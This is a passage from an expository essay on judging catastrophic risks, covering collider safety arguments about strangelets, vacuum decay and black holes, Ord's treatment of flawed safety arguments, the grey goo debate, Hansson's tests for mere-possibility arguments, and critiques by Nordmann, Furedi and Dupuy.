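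Let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues assumed that only the heaviest nuclei could make one, and only at RHIC's energy or above, which left very few natural collisions to count. They estimated that an average star would then contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, which have gathered strangelets over some 10¹⁰ years, so strangelets would destroy about

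2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ × p ÷ 10¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year.

Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues reasoned that if strangelets caused even half that number, or 0.0025 per galaxy per year, someone would have noticed. From this they estimated that p, the chance that a single collision produces a dangerous strangelet, is below 10⁻¹⁹. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth would then be below 2 in a billion per year.

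The same method gave a much weaker limit for the LHC, because cosmic rays with the required energy are rarer. The safety margin shrank by a factor of about 53,000, which would put the limit near 1 in 10,000 per year. Dar and colleagues pointed out that if iron nuclei make strangelets as readily as lead nuclei do, the margin would improve by a factor of about 100 billion. The limit depended far more on an assumption about strangelets than on the count of supernovae.

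Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield its surface. Their revised upper limits on the risk over RHIC's ten years were 2 in 100 billion, 2 in a million or 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic they were about the way strangelets form and move. They also reported a loophole in the supernova argument. A strangelet that lived longer than about a ten-millionth of a second might be able to destroy the Earth from inside a laboratory, but one created in space would decay before it reached a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further loopholes, though he noted that they did not affect the theoretical arguments against strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on those arguments. They argued that an assumption that defeats the astronomical limits does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

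### How small a limit has to be

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent showed that this does not follow. If the risk were 2 in a billion per year, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be about 63%.

The first version of the Brookhaven committee's report contained a similar mistake. The committee described limits as weak as about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at how this had happened. If RHIC were nearly certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be almost impossible. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only one on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a high risk,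 but almost no evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. The committee withdrew the reassuring remarks after Kent criticised them. But as he understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly based on the original version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

Kent's main complaint was that nobody had compared the limits with the size of the loss. The supernova limit comes to 2 in 100 million over ten years. With six billion people alive, the expected loss at that limit is

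0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 deaths.

The weakest of the Moon limits allows an expected 60,000 deaths. These figures are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk may well be zero. He judged a limit by whether people would accept the experiment if the risk were known to equal it. He thought no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. British rules on radioactive waste tolerated about a 1 in a million annual chance of an event that would kill around five people. Kent calculated that applying this standard consistently to the whole world's population would require the risk of destroying the Earth to be far below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, even without counting future generations.

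Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, under which a risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid, which is roughly 1 in a billion per year. Kent replied that people are not normally entitled to impose an avoidable danger on others because an unavoidable natural one exists. He conceded that the knowledge gained from a collider might save lives one day, which could justify taking a risk but would not make the risk negligible.

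### Why survival is weak evidence

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identifies another weakness in cosmic ray arguments. Suppose vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years. A few regions would survive for billions of years by luck, and any observers would have to live in one of them. They would see a long history without vacuum decay, just as observers would in a universe where it never happened. This is an observation selection effect, because people can only observe a past that allowed them to exist. It undermines the figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for vacuum decay, which depends on our region having survived.

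One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived. The other planets have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old. But this does not work for vacuum decay. A bubble expanding at the speed of light would reach us at the same moment as any light showing its approach, so nobody could see it destroy something else first.

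Tegmark and Bostrom estimated a limit on the risk of vacuum decay from when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters strike at random, on average once every τ years, the chance that a region survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, few regions survive long enough for planets to form late, so most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, which makes a short τ unlikely. Combining the formula with a model of planet formation, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is at least 1.1 billion years, or less than about one natural catastrophe per billion years. Using the Brookhaven report's estimate that natural events were at least 1,000 times more likely than colliders to trigger such a catastrophe, they put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion per year.

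Kent's reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), disputes both steps. A strangelet or an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet. For such threats, a planet that formed late is therefore as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, and its formation date gives no information about the risk. This objection is weaker for vacuum decay, because a bubble that passed through before then would have prevented the Earth from forming. Kent's objection to the factor of 1,000 is harder to answer. On the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, the factor is only about ten, which would weaken the limit to 1 in 10 billion per year.

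### Black holes and layers of argument

By the time CERN was building the LHC, some theories proposed that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, and that gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances. If they were right, the LHC might be able to make black holes after all. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces how the safety argument changed in response. In 2003 a CERN panel argued that any black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation, and in 2008 physicists produced a more complex argument that did not depend on evaporation alone. Scientists who keep replacing their arguments may be defending a fixed conclusion, or they may be learning. We can tell which by checking whether the latest argument would hold up if the earlier ones were wrong.

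Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, designed theirs to do so. It has three layers:

- **Decay.** Several independent derivations predict Hawking radiation. Quantum theory also implies that an object made by colliding particles can decay back into particles, which for these black holes should take about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
- **Charge.** If black holes were stable, most would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Matter slows charged objects, so the Earth or the Sun would already have trapped many made by cosmic rays. Both have survived. Only black holes that are stable and also lose their charge could be dangerous, and physicists expect the loss of charge to depend on much the same quantum effects as evaporation.
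- **Growth.** If black holes were both stable and neutral, their growth would depend on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If this is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to grow dangerously inside the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of stars, much faster than astronomers observe.

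The two ranges in the last layer overlap, so every distance falls within at least one of them. White dwarfs also solve the problem of speed, because they are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in stars. In one case, with seven dimensions of space and time, a black hole would consume a white dwarf within 80 million years, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

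Adding arguments helps most when they do not fail together. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in a billion. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that would ruin all three, that chance is at least 1 in 10,000. If the theory behind evaporation is wrong, black holes probably keep their charge as well, so the failure of the argument about decay makes the argument about charge more likely to hold. The argument about growth rests mostly on astronomy and the ordinary physics of falling matter.

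The people making the arguments were less independent. CERN's 2003 panel consisted of outside experts, according to Ellis and colleagues, but four of the five members of the 2008 group worked in CERN's theory division. One of them was Mangano, whose paper with Giddings supplied the group's main evidence on black holes. Checks by people with no stake in the collider would have protected better against a shared mistake, though the group's ties to CERN don't make the physics wrong.

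### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. Ord and colleagues worked out what a reader should believe after allowing for mistakes, which is the problem of argument failure. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

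Each term is a product of conditional probabilities, like the chance of a sequence of steps. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, the formula becomes

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

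P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the reported number smaller would hardly help. Even a proof that the disaster is impossible, which sets P(X|A) to zero, would leave the total at one in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. This is only a rough guide to physics, which may be less prone to error, but papers with serious mistakes can also go unretracted.

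To estimate the chance more carefully, Ord and colleagues consider errors of theory, modelling and calculation separately. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats its interior. Calculations can go wrong through simple slips. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. An argument is sound only if all three parts are good enough for the purpose:

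P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

If these probabilities were 99.9%, 99.5% and 99.9%, the argument would have about a 0.7% chance of being flawed, mostly because of the model.

Long arguments offer more opportunities for mistakes. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument of Dar and colleagues. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is

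1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

That is more than a million times larger than the stated limit of 2 in a billion per year, but it is the chance that the argument is flawed, while the limit applies to the chance of disaster. For flaws to add more risk than the limit allows, the yearly chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be above roughly 1 in 1.5 million.

Both sides of this debate made mistakes. Besides the committee's withdrawn remarks, Ord and colleagues mention the overlooked selection effect, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out after RHIC had been running for five years. Kent's critique misstated one of the committee's limits by a factor of two, an error he corrected in 2015 after a reader queried it. These errors show that experts can overlook flaws in a short, closely watched argument about the end of the world, though none of them showed that RHIC was dangerous.

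### A limit for the LHC

Ord and colleagues then asked how reliable the LHC's safety case would need to be. They counted only the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then

P(X) ≤ 1,000 ÷ 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015, or 1.5 in 10 million.

P(X) includes the term for a flawed argument, so P(X|not A) × P(not A) must also stay below 1.5 in 10 million. If only one in 10,000 safety cases of this quality contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. If one in 1,000 did, that chance would have to be below 0.015%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume such low values without a substantive argument, and concluded that the existing report should not be the last word on whether to run the LHC.

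The dispute is mostly about P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, which nobody knows how to measure. A mistake in the argument removes a reason for confidence, but a strangelet disaster would still require several unlikely conditions to hold. If each of the four conditions had a 10% chance even after the argument had failed, and the chances were independent, all four would hold with a probability of 0.01%, which is below both of the limits just given. But a flaw deep in the theory of quarks could make several of the conditions more likely at once. The method shows that the decision depends on a judgement of P(X|not A), though it does not give a probability that the LHC would destroy the Earth. The 2008 safety report did not estimate P(X|not A).

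### Objections to the method

A flawed report could have overestimated the danger as well as underestimated it. Taking flaws into account raises the estimate only if P(X|not A) is higher than P(X|A). But when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk can be only very slightly lower, while it could be much higher. For a report that calls a disaster 99.9999% certain, the same reasoning would lower the estimate.

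Another objection is that no argument is perfectly certain, so some doubt will always remain. Ord and colleagues accept this but answer that independent arguments can reduce the doubt, and they cite Giddings and Mangano's layered case as a good example. Having other people repeat the calculations also helps. The remaining doubt only has to be small enough given the stakes.

The most serious worry is that the method would rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and even a tiny probability, multiplied by billions of lives, may look unacceptable. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two expected losses cancel out. A collider is different because physicists have described specific ways that running it could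 destroy the world, but none that involve leaving it switched off.

This reply works for pencils, but it doesn't settle how plausible a mechanism must be before the risks on each side no longer balance. Abandoning a collider could also lead to deaths if its discoveries would have saved lives. If the mechanism is implausible enough, a decision-maker would be comparing two guesses, and enormous stakes would magnify both.

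Finally, the method applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake. They calculated what would follow if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their example, the estimate would be

0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in 10 million. That is ten times lower than their own answer but still a hundred times higher than the report's. A reader who is sceptical of the method therefore still has to make most of the correction.

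### What the collider's record can show

The LHC produced its first collisions in 2009 and, on 14 June 2026, its last before a long upgrade. CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons* puts the total at 54 million billion proton collisions in each of the two largest detectors, along with about 300 billion collisions of heavy nuclei. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The LHC would almost certainly have finished its run without incident even if it had carried a 1.5 in 10 million risk of destroying the Earth. And by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, survival is a poor test of even a large risk, because nobody would have been left to record the Earth's destruction.

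Some of the feared disasters would also be slow. If space and time have six dimensions in total, a stable black hole might take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth, even at the fastest growth Giddings and Mangano assume. Seventeen years without a disaster cannot rule that out, so the evidence against it is still the age of white dwarfs.

The collider's measurements are more useful evidence about safety than the fact that it has run without disaster. Ellis and colleagues planned to use the first thousand or so heavy-ion collisions to test whether particles emerge as if from a furnace, which is the basis of their argument against strangelets. If the results had been surprising, physicists would still have been alive to see them and would have had time to stop, so selection does not distort this kind of test. The same is true of the LHC's searches for new particles, which have set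 limits on what its collisions can produce.

CERN plans to restart the LHC in 2030 with a collision rate up to ten times that of its original design. Even with ten times as many collisions, cosmic rays have already carried out the equivalent of about 10,000 such programmes on Earth. A collider with much higher energy needs a new analysis, because fewer cosmic rays can match it. For a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, recalculated how many black holes it might make and how many the Earth would trap, and reassessed the evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars. They ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge, and for neutral ones they worked out which numbers of extra dimensions would allow dangerous growth within the lifetime of the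 Solar System.

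## Self-replicating nanomachines and arguments from mere possibility

In 1986, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines the size of large molecules that would build objects atom by atom. A machine that could build almost anything could also build a copy of itself, and Drexler calculated how fast the copies might multiply. If each machine takes 1,000 seconds to make another, their number doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours allow 36 doublings, which turn one machine into

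2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines.

Self-replicating nanomachines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, unless they ran out of raw material first. Drexler warned that machines able to feed on natural materials, as bacteria do, might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. This danger became known as grey goo.

The calculation shows how quickly doubling adds up, but not that anyone could build such a machine or that it would find enough to feed on. Some bacteria can double every 20 minutes, almost as fast as Drexler's imaginary machines, and they have not overrun the planet, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. The example of bacteria is less reassuring than the evidence from cosmic rays was for colliders, because cosmic rays had already produced collisions like the collider's many times, whereas a machine made of materials that no organism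 can digest would be new to nature.

### From grey goo to nanofactories

The fear reached a wide public in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine printed "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy thought that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could be more dangerous than earlier weapons because they might copy themselves. He proposed that people give up developing the technologies that are too dangerous. In Michael Crichton's later novel *Prey*, swarms of nanomachines turn on humans.

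In 2003, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their July 2004 report found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. It gave much more attention to nanoparticles, which companies were already making and which might be toxic. It advised factories and laboratories to treat the particles as hazardous until more was known.

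A month earlier, Drexler had argued that nobody needed to build the machines he had warned about. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, described "nanofactories", in which tiny machines stay fixed in place and work on chemicals that someone supplies. According to the paper's abstract, which Boing Boing (2004) quotes, such systems need "no ability to move about, use natural resources, or undergo incremental mutation". Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, outline an earlier design by Phoenix in which vast numbers of these machines work in parallel and later stages assemble their products into larger ones. A nanofactory might make the parts for another nanofactory, but, like a car factory, it could not replicate out of control.

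Phoenix and Drexler accepted that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, but thought one unlikely to succeed, partly because natural chemicals are too varied. University of Toronto Magazine illustrates this by contrasting the chemical make-up of a dandelion with that of a lion. This variety is a practical obstacle, but it doesn't prove that a replicator would fail, since dandelions and lions both contain proteins, fats and sugars, and bacteria feed on both. The argument about nanofactories is stronger, because nanofactories remove the main reason to build a free-living replicator. Someone might still build one as a weapon, and Phoenix and Drexler proposed a ban on building anything of the kind.

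Both men wanted molecular manufacturing to go ahead, so they had a reason to play down the danger. Drexler complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that talk of grey goo had hampered rational debate. But readers don't have to trust either man to judge whether a factory needs free-living machines.

Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or a nanofactory. Chemists have made molecular motors and switches, and three of them won the Nobel Prize in 2016 for this work. Researchers have also made DNA structures that copy themselves in the laboratory, but they have to supply the pieces and change the temperature and light to drive each round of copying. Outdoors, these structures could not gather the materials they need. Grey goo therefore remains a possible threat, but it is hard to call it plausible while nobody knows how to build the machine.

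### When a mere possibility should decide

Much of the debate about nanotechnology consists of mere possibility arguments, which Hansson divides into two forms:

- **Negative.** A can lead to B. B should not happen. Therefore, nobody should do A.
- **Positive.** A can lead to B. B should happen. Therefore, somebody should do A.

The argument for giving up nanotechnology because it can lead to grey goo has the negative form, while the argument for developing it because it can lead to devices that clear blocked arteries has the positive form. Neither argument includes a probability, and when uncertainty is great, there may be none to include.

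Hansson accepts some such arguments. He imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because the pistol might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should still put it down, because pulling the trigger could kill him and would give him only a moment's amusement.

Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on nanodevices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use. Stopping this research could also do harm, since the devices might cure people whom existing treatments cannot, so in this case the mere possibility of harm is not enough to decide the question.

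Anyone can invent endless mere possibility arguments, because small causes can have large and unpredictable effects. Almost any action, or failure to act, might provoke a social conflict that ends in a war. As with the dropped pencil, such possibilities cancel out, so Hansson sets them aside and keeps those specific to one of the options. To tell the two kinds apart, he asks whether the same argument would apply to other future technologies.

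Only a few of these arguments enter public debate, and people can go wrong by considering only those they happen to have heard, or by choosing those that suit the view they already hold. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, adds that a debate can become lopsided when only one side has rich or passionate campaigners. All the possibilities may then seem to support the same conclusion.

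### Alternative effects and alternative causes

Hansson proposes two tests, both of which require looking for a rival argument.

**Alternative effects.** An argument from a possible effect fails if the same action could also have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. One argument against nanotechnology is that it could lead to insect-sized flying robots that armies could use to attack. But armies could also use the robots to gather intelligence, which might prevent a war if better intelligence on all sides makes war less likely. A critic can reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and a defender can answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson does not settle this dispute, but he values the test because it makes both sides state their assumptions.

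**Alternative causes.** This test is whether the result is just as plausible if nobody takes the action. Critics have warned of a "nano divide" between people who have access to nanotechnology and people who don't, but such divides already exist in sanitation, medicine and computing, and any useful new technology might create another. Money withdrawn from nanotechnology would probably go to a technology with the same effect. The test also applies to promised benefits. Nanotechnology might make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, but nobody knows whether it is more likely to do so than biotechnology. That hope is therefore a reason to support research in general, not nanotechnology in particular.

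Scientific evidence can strengthen the tests. Opponents of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine say that it may cause autism, and no study can rule this out with complete certainty. But studies have found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has described a plausible mechanism. Hansson points out that it is then equally possible that the vaccine protects against autism. The two possibilities cancel out, leaving the vaccine's known benefits.

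### Testing the argument from grey goo

Hansson did not apply his tests to grey goo himself. Their result depends on which action the argument is meant to stop. Suppose first that someone wants to end all work on molecular manufacturing.

This argument passes the test of alternative effects only if it has no equally strong rival. Cheap solar power is a more plausible result than grey goo, but it matters less than the survival of life on Earth. A better rival is a medical nanomachine that stops a pandemic that would otherwise kill nearly everyone. For that to happen, the pandemic would have to come, the machines exist in time, and every other defence fail. For grey goo, someone would have to build a machine that industry does not need, and it would have to feed on natural materials and spread faster than people could destroy it. Nobody can say which story is more plausible, and that is enough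 to defeat the argument under Hansson's rule, because the rival only has to be no less plausible as far as anyone can tell.

The test of alternative causes gives a less clear result. If one country stops its research, another may build the replicators in secret, so a ban in a single country might achieve little. This objection is weaker against a treaty that most countries enforce. An engineered microbe might also do similar damage without any nanotechnology, but it would be a danger whether or not the research went ahead, and grey goo would add to that danger. The risk from the microbe could offset the benefit of abandoning nanotechnology only if abandoning it made the microbe more likely, for example by moving researchers and money into biology.

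A narrower argument, for banning only nanomachines that can copy themselves outdoors from natural materials, is stronger. A nanofactory could still make the machines that might stop a pandemic, so the need for them is no longer an objection to the ban. Free-living replicators might have some special use, such as cleaning up the oceans, but not one as important as avoiding the end of life. And this disaster cannot happen unless someone builds such a machine. The narrower argument therefore passes both tests, at least for a ban that other countries also observe. Obeying the ban would mean giving up little, as with putting down the pistol. It is close to the ban that Phoenix and Drexler proposed, and much less restrictive than giving up the whole field.

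### The five steps

In 2011, Hansson combined the tests with other checks in a procedure for judging mere possibility arguments:

1. Search for arguments that point in different directions, including ones that nobody has yet raised.
2. Use science to refute some of them or make them more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. A possibility is more serious if it is new, if its effects have no clear limit in space or time, or if it would disturb a complex system such as an ecosystem.
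5. Look back on the decision from several imagined futures and find a choice that would be defensible in all of them.

Grey goo would rank high on every criterion in step 4. It would effectively be a new kind of organism, its copies could spread without a fixed limit, and it would attack living things directly. Even a weak argument about grey goo therefore deserves some attention once the argument has passed the earlier steps.

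Hansson (2007) explains the last step in *Hypothetical Retrospection* with the example of a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If there is never a fire, she can still defend the purchase, because a fire was possible when she made it. If there is a fire, she may wish she had bought a sprinkler system, but she can still defend her decision if a fire was unlikely and the sprinklers would have used money she needed for other investments.

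Hansson judges each choice by the information available when it was made and by the values the decision-maker holds now, so his method differs from trying to avoid regret. Someone who refuses to put her savings into a risky company may regret it when the company booms, although she chose correctly given what she knew. Hansson also thinks the method describes how people react to accidents better than expected loss does. After a fatal accident, a company rarely says that the deaths were an acceptable part of a policy beneficial on average.

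Sometimes every option looks wrong from at least one future. Hansson's rule is then to choose the option whose worst verdict is least bad. If f(a, v) measures how seriously option a violates moral requirements when seen from future v, the decision-maker should choose the a for which

the largest value of f(a, v), over all the futures v,

is as small as possible. Suppose that a government scores its options from 0 (fully acceptable) to 10. Allowing everything might score 10 in a future where a replicator escapes. Banning all nanotechnology might score 6 in a future where people die of diseases that it could have cured. Banning only free-living replicators might score 3 at worst, in a future where someone breaks the ban despite reasonable inspections. The government should then choose the narrow ban.

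The scores reflect what people knew about probabilities, so a very unlikely disaster does not automatically count for as much as a likely one. But the scores are still moral judgements. Someone who thinks the government should have expected cheating might replace the 3 with a 9, and the rule would then favour banning the whole field. People can also imagine unlimited futures, so the method shares some of the difficulty it is supposed to solve. In practice, Hansson advises looking for the future in which each option would be hardest to defend.

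### Nordmann's "if and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks people should spend far less time on such futures. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes a kind of statement that begins with a possible technology and ends with a consequence that seems to need attention now. "If we could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder" is a reasonable hypothetical. It becomes a trick when someone drops the "if" and says that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder, which turns an improbable future into a present duty.

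Nordmann finds the same trick in the claim that societies must prepare a new kind of economy because molecular manufacturing will bring global abundance. His example is the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, Phoenix's organisation. Writing for the Center in *Grey Goo in Perspective*, Treder (2004) had said that fear of runaway replicators diverts attention from more serious risks of molecular manufacturing. Nordmann considers those other risks a distraction too, because people who worry about them also assume that the technology will arrive.

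He objects that people confuse what nature allows with what humans can build. He also argues that ethical concern is scarce. While philosophers debated mind-reading machines, they paid less attention to electrical implants that were already changing the moods of patients with brain disorders. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first looked for evidence that the trend was real and then asked how to slow it. He wants ethicists to start with current research and ask why anyone should accept its promises.

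But a future can seem incredible and still arrive. Nordmann ridiculed a forecast about devices that let paralysed people communicate through brain signals. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and the forecast extrapolated this trend to the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023, two American teams reported implants that decoded patients' attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but much less so than Nordmann supposed. He was right that the devices do not read thoughts in general, since they detect attempts to speak. He also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for asking people to consider that human-level AI might exist by 2050, but few people would now call that possibility a distraction.

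These cases show that Nordmann's filter can exclude the wrong things. They don't vindicate every speculation, though, and the fact that nobody has built an assembler in forty years counts in his favour. Hopster, who writes about how moral values may change, also wants to exclude possibilities with no serious chance of coming true, but notes that little thought has gone into what a plausibility requirement should be.

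### Furedi and the millennium bug

In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, the sociologist Frank Furedi makes the broader criticism that Western societies have moved from asking how likely a harm is to asking what could go wrong, and then treat the answer as if it were likely. In his view, people come to treat ignorance as a reason to act, because a threat nobody understands seems worse than one they can measure.

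This way of thinking can be used to argue for war as well as for caution. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, President George W. Bush said that America could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. Furedi sees the same reasoning in environmental campaigns that demand action before there is evidence of harm. The argument for war is weak by Hansson's test of alternative effects, because an invasion could also make the world more dangerous. Furedi quotes the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern, who concluded that the invasion of Iraq had done so.

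Furedi's main peacetime example is the millennium bug. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, preachers predicted the end of the world, and a well-known Wall Street economist warned of a possible famine in the United States. The consulting firm Gartner predicted that 30% of companies worldwide would have a critical software failure. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, and there was no catastrophe. Furedi calls the episode a costly delusion and points out that many of those who raised the alarm were selling repairs.

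But we would expect a quiet New Year whether the bug was harmless or the repairs worked. To tell which, we need to know what unrepaired computers would have done, and Furedi offers no evidence of that. Tests provide some evidence. When the car maker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants forward to the end of 1999, the security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks used for paying workers failed.

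More evidence comes from faults that the repairs missed. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in early 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. Staff did not discover the error until May.

Other evidence supports Furedi. Italy and Russia did much less to prepare than Britain or the United States but had few serious failures. The comparison is imperfect, because Italy and Russia depended less on computers and could use software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. It is still strong evidence against the predictions of famine and social collapse. Without repairs, many systems would probably have failed and some people would have been harmed, but civilisation would have survived. Nobody knows how much of the spending on repairs was necessary.

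The bug is therefore a poor example of acting on a mere possibility. Programmers could read the code, change the date on a computer and see what happened. They knew the mechanism but not how far the damage would spread. Furedi is right to dismiss the apocalyptic predictions, but he mistakenly treats the repairs as part of the same delusion.

### Treating the catastrophe as if it were coming

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy explains that people have to believe a catastrophe is possible before they will prevent it. If they succeed, it never happens, so it continues to seem impossible and the effort often looks wasted.

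Dupuy thinks that disbelief is a greater obstacle than uncertainty. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before 1914 a European war had seemed to him both probable and impossible, and that when it came he was struck by how easily it became real. Dupuy also cites a finding that communities tend to recognise a danger only to the extent that they think it has a solution. On this view, more research may not lead people to act, because they already know about the danger but do not believe in it.

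The concern about nanotechnology in Dupuy and Grinbaum's *Living with Uncertainty* (2005) does not depend on Drexler's replicators. They expect engineers to start complex processes deliberately, in order to be surprised by the results, and they think nobody will be able to predict where such processes lead. Forecasting is harder still because people react to a forecast and so change the future it describes.

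Dupuy and Grinbaum propose treating the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future. They say people should form an image of it that is "sufficiently catastrophic to be repulsive and sufficiently credible" to make them prevent it, and keep revising the image as they learn more. They quote the head of London's police, who said in March 2004 that some terrorist attack was inevitable and that his job was to make sure it did not happen. Sixteen months later, bombers killed 52 people in London. The police had stopped other attacks, so the bombings do not refute the method, but they show that the commissioner's "inevitable" was more than a figure of speech.

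The remedy seems to contradict itself. If people prevent the catastrophe, it was never part of the future, so they were guided by something false. Dupuy answers by adding the words "barring an accident". Prevention works with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a very small chance of failure. Because ε is never zero, the catastrophe remains part of the future and can still frighten people into preventing it. He insists that this is a different conception of time, not just a way of saying that prevention might fail. But a fire brigade can train as if a fire were certain without changing its view of time, and the practical advice seems to require nothing more.

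Hansson also asks people to look back from an imagined future, but he would judge them only by what they knew when they decided. Dupuy and Grinbaum think that the outcome matters too. People judge a drunk driver who skids and kills a child much more harshly than one who skids in the same way across an empty crossing. Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that a society that gambles with its future cannot excuse itself by showing that the odds were good.

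This method gives a society a strong reason to take catastrophe seriously, but Dupuy and Grinbaum provide no test for choosing which catastrophe to focus on. A society could use the method to fix attention on grey goo, polywater or a computer failure that ends civilisation, and nobody can live as if all of them were inevitable.

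## The pause on recombinant DNA research

Nobody could test the danger of grey goo because nobody could build the machines, but in the early 1970s biologists began to fear organisms they were just learning to make. They had found ways to cut DNA from one species and join it to DNA from another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. A bacterium that received such DNA could copy the foreign genes each time it divided. Researchers hoped to use these bacteria to study genes and make drugs such as insulin, but some worried that they might create a new disease.

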